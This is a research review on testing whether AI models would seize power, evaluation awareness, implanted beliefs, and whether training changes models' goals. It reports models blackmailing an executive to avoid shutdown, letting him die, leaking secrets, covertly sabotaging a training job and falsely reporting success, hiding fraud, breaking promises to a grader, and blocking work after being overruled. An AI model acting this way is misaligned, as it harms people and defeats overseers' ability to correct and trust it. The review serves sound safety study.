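It is hard to say whether a language model believes anything, so researchers usually use a working definition. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if the fact were true. Under this definition, a model can be right or wrong about whether it has decisive power.

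| | It has decisive power | It lacks decisive power |
|---|---|---|
| It believes it has the power | A real opening, which nobody can observe safely | A staged opening, which testers can observe safely if nothing the model does reaches the outside world |
| It does not believe so | An opening it has missed or taken for a test, which people can observe until it notices | Ordinary use, which people observe all day |

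The takeover claim is about a model that has decisive power and knows it, but nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary use. A model that hadn't noticed an opportunity to take power would look just like one in ordinary use, and nobody could be sure that it would keep missing the opportunity. A model might also mistake a real opportunity for part of a test, which could make it more reckless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, but they broke into a real company.

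How a model acts when given a staged opportunity to gain power is good evidence of how it would act in a real one if it believes in the staged opportunity as firmly as it would in a real one, and if nothing but belief affects its choice. Neither condition is easy to meet.

### Sixteen models and an inbox

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known tests that give models staged chances to misuse power. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2025), describes them. Researchers told each of 16 models that it was working as a company's email agent. They gave it access to the company's email and the ability to send messages, and usually a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Five leading models, each from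 a different company, blackmailed him in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the highest rate.

In another set of runs, nobody threatened the model. Its company's new plans conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential documents. The researchers made clear that the model would face no negative consequences for refusing. All 16 models leaked the documents at least sometimes, from 4 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 per cent for several others. In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. On average the models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time, though Sonnet 3.7 never did. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, the only misconduct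 was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick.

The models acted on the openings they were shown, but the scenarios also put them under threat. Anthropic built the blackmail scenario to leave the model two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing Kyle, and some versions included emails in which colleagues had already failed to change his mind. In terms of the inequality, the affair gave the model a plan with a fair chance of success, while the threat of replacement lowered B, the value of carrying on benignly. A model with decisive power would have little to fear from Kyle, so these rates may reflect how cornered models behave more than how powerful ones would.

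*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately how threats and opportunities affect a model's behaviour. It has 35 office scenarios in seven industries. In each, a model doing routine tasks comes across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of its access to data, and an opportunity for misconduct, such as deceiving its operators or getting round a control. The researchers also made versions with the threat, the opportunity or both removed, and ran each version 25 times. The figures below are the percentages of runs in which a model misbehaved.

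| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The runs with an opportunity and no threat come closest to the position of a model with decisive power. Removing the threat nearly halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's misconduct but made little difference to Grok's, and GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved slightly more without it. The prizes in these runs were small, though, compared with something like control of a government.

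Some of the misconduct may have occurred without the model believing it had an opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 per cent of runs with both a threat and an opportunity. Yet only about 30 per cent of its responses contained reasoning in which it noticed the threat and the opportunity, recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and explained its choice. If a model does harm without understanding its situation, the test has not measured what it does when it believes it has power.

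Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for newer kinds of failure. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has overruled its two objections. In the clearest run, Gemini found that the training program would load any file in a certain folder without checking it. It put a file full of zeros there, so the training appeared to work but changed nothing, and it reported success. It admitted this only when the lead asked directly. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and ten other models never did so covertly in 200 runs, although most sometimes blocked the work openly. The rates don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that would produce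 such failures, partly by trying versions on Gemini.

### When the model suspects a test

The 2025 researchers also asked models to consider, before acting, whether they were in an evaluation. Salib reports that the models blackmailed, leaked and killed less when they suspected the scenario was fake than when they took it to be real. We would expect this if models behaved well partly because they thought they were being tested. But the runs were grouped by what the models themselves concluded, so the suspicion may not have caused the better behavior. A model already inclined to decline might have written that the situation looked staged as one more reason to do so.

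An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the models' suspicion directly. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing models' awareness of the test reliably increased their misbehaviour. That is much better evidence that suspicion itself restrains models, at least those models in those tests.

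The pattern is not universal. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the other episodes. But in one episode of the same benchmark, a model reasoned that the right answer in a "simulated eval" may be to refuse, then poured the hazardous liquid anyway because the operator had told it to. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is no real difference.

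A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with when the model doesn't state it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six openly available models had a direction in its internal numbers that separates test questions from ordinary conversation. At the best layer of each model, this direction ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But a judge found no mention of a test in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The internal signal also hardly predicted which answers would mention one, with a correlation below 0.19. Counting the runs in which a model says "this is a test" may therefore miss most of the runs in which its internal signal marks the question as a test.

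Developers have started to discount their own results for this reason. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results of its blackmail scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested and probably also knew when it didn't say so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voices such suspicions significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model does not always put into words.

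A test that stages an opening for takeover can miss a patient system that is only slightly suspicious, even if it would catch a rasher one. Suppose the ambitious system from earlier, which tries only if its chance of success is above 0.9, thinks its plan would work 95 per cent of the time if the opening were real and never in a test. It must then be about 95 per cent sure that the opening is real before it tries, so a 6 per cent suspicion that it is being tested would stop it. A system with the same plan that acts on anything better than even odds would still try unless its suspicion were above 47 per cent.

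The same caution would hold back the ambitious system when it had a real opportunity, as long as it couldn't tell real opportunities from fake ones. Frequent, convincing fakes are therefore a safeguard as well as a test. But a patient system could wait for a real opportunity that comes with evidence too hard to fake. A tester can invent an inbox in an afternoon, but not ten years of scientific progress or a factory that the model has been running for months.

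### Playing a part

A model that blackmails Kyle may be continuing a story about an AI that blackmails someone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this largely explains the 2025 results for Claude. Claude's safety training then consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when a scenario gave the model tools and a crisis, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on their makers. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training a model on invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail, made it misbehave less. A larger set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

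A model may also misbehave in a test to please the researchers. The title of the paper that summarises OpenAI and Apollo's work attributes some misalignment in tests to this motive. If that is right, a model that recognises a test may behave worse because of it, so removing its suspicion that it is being tested could make its conduct look better or worse, depending on the model.

The role-play explanation weakens the case that these models have a settled wish to survive or to rule. It does less to show that they would be safe with power. A model encounters both real and invented crises as text in its prompt, so if it treats an invented one as the opening of a thriller, it may well treat a real one that way too. Blackmail would harm Kyle just as much if the model were playing a character. The explanation does change how we would expect a model to behave, since its conduct would then depend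 on how much its situation resembles a story, and a dull transfer of administrative control over several years doesn't resemble one much.

Kutasov and colleagues also show why good scores on these scenarios have become hard to interpret. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, which lowered its misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and carried over better to other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its good score on the test is therefore not a reliable measure of how it would behave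 in other situations.

### Training a model to believe it

Researchers can train a model to believe something false instead of setting a scene and hoping that the model takes it seriously. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, synthetic document fine-tuning, in *Believe It or Not*. Suppose the false fact is that people bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, not 350. A language model first writes several paragraphs about a world in which this is true, with supporting details, then plans and writes tens of thousands of documents from that world, such as news reports, textbook pages and academic papers. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict all of the text, much as it first learned about the world.

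They then tested how deep the belief went in three ways. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to see whether the belief carried over to related tasks. They had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. They also trained simple detectors of truth and falsehood on the model's internal numbers, to see whether the belief looked like knowledge there. When a model was only told the false claim in its prompt, it used the claim in the related task but abandoned it under argument. Beliefs from invented documents mostly held, even when the model reasoned for longer before answering.

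Implanted beliefs were less robust when the fact was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a passage that stated it. A stricter detector, trained to find any difference between implanted facts and true statements, caught most of the implanted facts and missed only the most plausible ones. It relied partly on features that also respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that a model may store some implanted beliefs a little like suppositions.

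To avoid training a new model for every falsehood, Sutradhar and Roger trained one small model on documents about thousands of false facts. They put each document's false fact before it, in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe whatever appeared there. On simple questions about false facts it had not seen in training, the model treated the falsehood as its own knowledge 86 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent before training. These beliefs were weaker under argument, though, than those from separate training runs.

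The blackmail scenario shows the limits of the method. Sutradhar and Roger told a larger model that the mailbox was a live company account. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without this statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where it appeared in the prompt. The model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. They do not claim that the model believed the statement, because it may just have gone along with what it was told. The training had also changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. The model blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs before it and 33 of 240 after. Implanting a belief can thus alter the disposition being tested.

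"You are all-powerful" would be much harder to implant in a model than "nobody reads this log". The model can't check whether anyone reads the log, and the claim is ordinary. The claim to total power contradicts nearly everything the model has read about AI, so it belongs with the implanted facts that stay brittle. It also implies many other facts. If the model rules the world, it must have gained control somehow, perhaps through a war or a treaty, and there must be some reason it is still answering email. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and left connected systems of belief to future work.

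A weak model that believes it is omnipotent will also soon mistype a command or lose track of a file, and each mistake is evidence against the belief. Even if it kept the belief, it would lack the plans that go with it. A successor that could really take over would presumably see several ways to do it and know roughly what each would require, whereas today's model would believe only that it could. A tester can make a model believe that it has access to a system, but cannot give it detailed beliefs about how to run a campaign it is unable to plan. Implanted beliefs are therefore best suited to cases in which power would come from new access, such as control of a ministry's payroll system, and least suited to cases in which it would come from skill.

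### What a model says it would do

Asking a model what it would do with power would take much less work than testing how it behaves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) used questions that begin "If you had complete autonomy" to draw out models' intentions. It found that when researchers realigned models that training had made broadly misaligned, the models' answers shifted. So a model's description of itself can reflect a large change in its character.

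Asking a model what it would do is much less useful for telling one situation from another. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models misbehaved or failed under various conditions in nine sets of tests, and asked the models to predict those rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants as a class. The one consistent difference was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

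For agentic misalignment, the kind of test closest to the takeover claim, a model's self-description reached a correlation of 0.19, while observing the model in newly written scenarios of the same kind reached 0.56. This gives some support for using staged opportunities to misbehave rather than interviews, although observation also did poorly across all nine sets, at 0.14. The models in the 2025 study had scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but misbehaved once they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

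In a forum argument about Claude 3 Opus, a reader and an Anthropic researcher disagreed about how much weight to give a model's words. In experiments where the model had learned that its developer was training it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare, it tried several times to email Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In one letter it promised to "resist to the greatest extent possible having my values overwritten". The reader concluded that a model with the power to prevent its own retraining would use it. The researcher replied that open objection was good behaviour, and that the letter was weak evidence of what the model would do "when push-comes-to-shove", if it made sense to talk about that at all. He thought the blackmail scenario was better evidence, though not easy to interpret.

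The researcher seems right about the promise, since people write such things in letters of protest. But the model did send the letter, apparently believing that the training was real, and it chose to protest openly. That counts a little in its favour, though how much depends on what else it could have done, and it had few ways to stop the training.

### What real power adds

Even if testers solved all these problems and gave a model a firm, false belief that it could take over, that model would still differ from one with real power, whose plans would work.

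A system's estimate of its chances changes as its actions succeed. Imagine a system that thinks the world's defences are equally likely to be weak, in which case each step of its plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, or strong, in which case each has a 10 per cent chance. It can win only if they are weak, so it puts its chances at 50 per cent and does nothing. Then two such steps succeed in the course of ordinary work, without anyone intending to tempt it. Its estimate rises to 90 per cent after the first and to nearly 99 after the second, which is past the ambitious system's threshold for acting. A tester can easily fake one success, but faking a long run of them means simulating a world whose defences keep failing.

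Real opportunities also lead to further ones. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert people, who would restart it. It looked for a subtler kind of sabotage, found the unchecked folder, and only then thought of a file full of zeros. In a staged world, a model can discover only what the tester has put there or what the simulator makes up as it goes along.

Behavior over long periods is also hard to test. Testers can skip the early stages of a long plan by writing the model's first moves for it and watching whether it carries on. But *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several recent models, when asked about misaligned turns written for them, correctly denied having produced them. A model that refuses to continue a coup someone else began may still continue one it began itself. And if holding power changes an AI model over time, as it is often said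 to change people, a test that lasts an afternoon will not show it.

The same conduct can also have a different effect when a model has more power. Another part of the argument about Claude 3 Opus was about a model that refuses to help with its own retraining but doesn't obstruct it. Today that is harmless, because engineers can do the work themselves. If AI systems did all the training, refusing would be very close to sabotage. A reader compared this to a president disobeying the courts, which does more damage than an employee turning down a task because a president is harder to replace. A test could therefore record the refusal accurately and still mislead people about the effect it would have later.

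The best reply to most of this is that anyone who seizes power decides to do so before having it, based on beliefs about what will happen. The plan's success, the options that success opens up and the effects of ruling all come later, so they can't influence that decision. If the question is only whether a model would make the attempt, a tester needs to reproduce only the beliefs it would have when deciding. Even the system that gains confidence from two lucky steps chooses based on what it believes at that point, and a tester who knew those beliefs could reproduce them in a test.

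This reply is very strong for a sudden grab, but weaker where no single choice decides the outcome. Lynch and colleagues give a small example from a fraud case. GPT-5.5, working on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company, sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then drafted an answer to a puzzled investor that left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder, and later deleted the record of the transfer from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run it helped at first, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors, against the founder's instructions. Testing the model at any one of these points would have given a poor idea of what it did at the others.

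Companies and governments may hand control to AI systems in much the same way, one task at a time, without any system ever believing that it is choosing to take over. The reply also covers only seizing power, not what a system would do with power that people had given it. The beliefs that matter are those of a future, more capable model. Testers might reproduce those beliefs in a current model, but it would still have today's weights.

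## Do capability gains change a model's goals or reveal them?

Suppose a developer offers the same staged opportunity to two checkpoints from one training run. The early checkpoint does not take it, but the later one, which plans much better, does. The developer would like to know whether the early checkpoint already had the same goals as the later one.

Three hypotheses could explain the difference. The reveal hypothesis is that the early checkpoint already had the goals and lacked only the ability to act on them. The change hypothesis is that the training that added the ability also altered the goals. The formation hypothesis is that the early checkpoint had no settled goals about power, and that such goals form only as a model becomes more capable.

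If capability gains reveal a model's goals, the takeover claim can be true of the present model, and testers can learn about its successors by studying it. If training changes the goals, testers need to study the training. If goals form late, the present model may not yet have definite goals for the claim to describe.

### One observation, three explanations

Under the inequality used earlier, with failure valued at 0, a system attempts a takeover when p·S > B, where p is its chance of success, S is the value of succeeding, and B is the value of carrying on benignly. Suppose B is 0.9 and training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95.

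Under the reveal hypothesis, S stays at 1, so the left side rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and passes 0.9. Under the change hypothesis, training also raises S from 0.5 to 1, so the left side rises from 0.25 to 0.95. Under the formation hypothesis, S at the early checkpoint is 1 in some runs and 0.5 in others, depending on chance and the wording of the prompt, and training makes it consistently 1.

| Hypothesis | Early checkpoint, p = 0.5 | Early checkpoint if p were 0.95 | Later checkpoint, p = 0.95 |
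|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | never attempts | always attempts | always attempts |
| Change | never attempts | never attempts | always attempts |
| Formation | never attempts | attempts in some runs | always attempts |

Testers who compare the two checkpoints see the same thing under all three hypotheses. The hypotheses differ only in what the early checkpoint would have done with better chances, which ordinary testing does not show.

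Continued good conduct is just as ambiguous. If the later checkpoint also doesn't take the opportunity, its goals may have been decent from the start, training may have made them decent, or they may not have formed yet. It may also have bad goals but still too little chance of success to act on them.

### Goals that were there from the start

The formulas for a fixed goal and a widening set of options show that the reveal hypothesis is coherent, but they assume the goal stays fixed. The best empirical argument for the hypothesis comes from the optimists. One argues on LessWrong that developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning to ever smarter models, and that the models have only got better at following their developers' intentions. On this account, a model learns what is good and bad while learning to predict text, a little further training makes it prefer the good, and more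 capability then lets it act on that preference better.

Readers disputed the facts. One pointed out that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when it was instructed to report that a task was impossible. But the hypothesis that capability gains reveal a model's goals doesn't require those goals to be good, so a tendency to cheat that persists from one model to the next would fit it equally well.

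Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect a model's early habits to persist. Training can reward only what a model tries, so a habit that is common at the start gets more chances to earn reward than a rare one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect. Geodesic therefore focuses on what a model is like just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. If early habits largely determine which habits survive, an early checkpoint is a fair guide to a later one, unless training rewards a rare habit strongly enough to overcome its rarity.

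### Goals that training adds

Suppose that in 10 per cent of its attempts, a model thinks about how the grader (the program that scores its answers) will check its work. These attempts succeed 50 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent. If the developer trains the model to imitate its own successes, the model will think about the grader in 15.6 per cent of its attempts in the next round. If the success rates stay the same, this share will reach about 59 per cent after five rounds and about 95 per cent after ten.

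An equation that George Price devised for biological evolution gives the same result. Leaving out a term for changes that happen during copying, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

The covariance measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. In the example it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018. Dividing that by the average reward of 0.32 gives the increase in the trait's frequency, 5.6 percentage points. The trait becomes more common if it appears more often in successful attempts, even if the developer never rewards it directly and it doesn't cause the success.

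*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) begins with a very simple system that chooses one of 16 actions in response to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score for each action, but the researchers gave the actions a second trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and dwindled when it was negative. The researchers then tested how well Price's equation tracks traits in small language models.

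*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) formally describes the training pressures that make traits more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can make it dominate even if it starts out very rare.

Training on varied tasks might favor reward-seeking over narrower habits, as a small example shows. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of any strategy that earned reward in it, and there are 12 rounds. At the start, a habit that suits one kind of task is 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If all 12 rounds use that kind of task, the odds of both grow 4,096-fold and the habit is still 1,000 times as common. Now suppose each round uses a different kind of task, and each task has its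 own habit with the same head start. Each habit doubles only once, but reward-seeking doubles 12 times because it earns reward in every round, so it ends up about twice as common as any one habit.

The example fits the change hypothesis, although a defender of the reveal hypothesis could reply that reward-seeking was there from the start, in one attempt out of a thousand. The early checkpoint's usual behavior would have given no hint of it, and it spread because training rewarded it. Different rewards would have spread a different strategy and might have added just as much skill. The example also suggests why goals and capability may change together, since developers make models more capable partly by training them on more, and more varied, tasks.

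### Four checkpoints of one run

The most direct evidence that this happens in a leading model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI. It defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developer intends will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, so the researchers had to separate the two goals.

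To test whose preferences a model follows, researchers used invented documents to implant opposite beliefs in two copies of it. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. Beliefs about only one authority were too ambiguous. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

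Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had not yet received any safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, the leadership and EU law.

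The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while the leadership insisted on honesty. Other documents swapped the two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
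|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty had come to depend on the grader. It kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

The change hypothesis explains this most naturally, but a version of the reveal hypothesis could too. Perhaps the early checkpoint's goal of getting a high score was just as strong, but the checkpoint was worse at remembering the documents or working out what they implied. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and several others, and found that none adequately explained the results. The late checkpoint had also not become much more responsive to beliefs about the other authorities, which counts against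 the reveal hypothesis. However, the trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a training-course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result. It does suggest that reinforcement learning does not always make models seek reward, as one would expect if the outcome depends on the details of training.

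Two further comparisons used models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it raised the shift from 2 to 15 points. In each comparison, both versions started from the same model, so the extra training very probably caused the difference.

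It is unclear what a reward-seeking model would do with decisive power. Its good conduct has been tied to a grader, and nobody would be able to grade it then. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case it might try to seize the process that assigns its reward. They also distinguish a model that values reward for itself from one that pursues reward to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining, though their method does not tell the two apart. The second kind would lose its reason to please graders once they could no longer affect what it cared about.

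Experimenters can vary training histories much more freely in small systems. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training pipelines, and tested which goals they pursued in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identified salient features as one driver of the agents' behaviour. Work of this kind could show which parts of a training history shape a goal, but such small agents are very different from a language model that can run a year-long project.

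### Goals that form late

Thane Ruthenis argued for something like the formation hypothesis in a 2023 essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He wrote that the classic fears about AI concern systems that, like people, can model the world, plot in private and choose actions for their consequences. He accepted optimists' arguments that language models do none of this, but concluded that they therefore belong to a different class of system and that their good conduct is no guide to how the dangerous class would behave. He compared extrapolating from them to studying gorilla neurology in order to win moral philosophy debates against humans.

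He also thought that language models were safe for the same reasons that they were limited, so any change that removed the limits would remove the safety. In particular, he worried that a researcher might correctly conclude that present models are harmless and stop thinking about the question. The researcher might later find a small design change that gets round some limitation, and not notice that the earlier conclusion depended on that limitation.

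One reader objected that "nearly no data" was much too strong. The reader agreed that the ordinary good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but thought people could learn a good deal from careful experiments on present models, including models deliberately made to misbehave. The reader also saw about a 15 per cent chance of a future in which AI agents are very capable but can plan only by writing their reasoning down, so people could inspect their schemes. Another commenter thought this was much more likely. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, but maintained that the processes inside today's models may not include everything that would matter in a more general system.

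Ruthenis expected that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without their becoming agents, and this part of his argument is out of date. Since then, about 700 agents built on language models have joined an attack on Hugging Face. In one run of the promise-breaking test, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a late o3 checkpoint decided to promise not to use the tool and then use it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception". Models that do this are closer to the dangerous class than Ruthenis supposed, so evidence from them is more relevant than he allowed and also less comforting.

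### Do preferences become more definite?

If goals form with capability, a more capable model should have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) on 18 open and 5 proprietary models. They described 500 possible states of the world, including receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders so that any bias toward the first option would cancel out.

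From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. They assumed that the value of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with a spread σ(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns a distance into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to one half. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and each has a spread of 1, the model picks the better one 76 per cent of the time. If each has a spread of 0.5, it picks the better one 92 per cent of the time. A preference can thus become more definite without its average moving at all.

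More capable models were more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular, as when a model prefers a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop value systems in a meaningful sense as they grow.

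The experiment measures consistency in stated preferences, which could come from knowledge instead of goals. A larger model can better predict how a sensible assistant or a typical person would answer, and could give those answers consistently without being disposed to act on them. The format also hides indifference, because a model with no preference still has to choose a letter. The models differ in training as well as size, so the trend can't show that capability itself made the difference.

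Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined what models do when they fail. They divided a model's error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias, since its average is right, and a variance of 16. Their errors are equally large, but only the first model makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the model's "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would score close to 0.

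The researchers put the same questions to each model at least 30 times, covering science and general knowledge, software engineering and safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the less coherent its failures were, even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models failed more coherently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As those models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

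Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their results count against a simple formation hypothesis in which every gain in capability makes behaviour more coherent. They do not contradict the findings on preferences, because answering "A" or "B" is a very short task, and larger models were also more coherent on easy questions in this study.

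This may not apply to takeover, for two reasons. The measure needs a right answer to compare with, and questions about what a model wants don't have one. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people intended. They warn that where the two differ, the resulting error could come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. A grader that rewards broken promises would create such a mismatch.

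Software can also make a model more coherent without changing its weights. When several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same question were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, 90 per cent of its error is inconsistent. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.28, so the total error falls from 10 to 1.28, and 78 per cent of what is left is consistent. A bias that was hard to see among the inconsistent errors now accounts for most of the error, as the reveal hypothesis would predict. An agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't undo the first one before trying the second.

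### Twenty-three models in eleven offices

The UK's AI Security Institute designed an experiment to test whether more capable models misbehave more strategically. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 models in 11 office settings, each of which offered a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of the settings independently and collected 628,653 samples.

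Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. They included whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people around it, whether it faced replacement, whether anyone would review its actions and whether the misconduct would achieve anything. The other six, such as the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about how to behave, had less to do with strategy.

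The researchers measured effects in odds, because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent matters more than a rise from 50 to 54. The first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by only 1.2. To compare the two groups of features, they built one statistical model that used only the strategic features, one that used only the others, and one that used all 12. If A, B and C are the improvements in fit that these bring over a model with no features, the strategic share is

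(A − B + C) / 2C

If the strategic features alone improved the fit by 60, the other features alone by 40, and all of them together by 100, the strategic share would be 60 per cent.

The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most models. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend in the weight of strategic features. If strategic goals were forming or being revealed as models improved, we would expect that weight to grow. It may be growing too slowly to show in this range of capability, and the result depended somewhat on how the researchers measured it.

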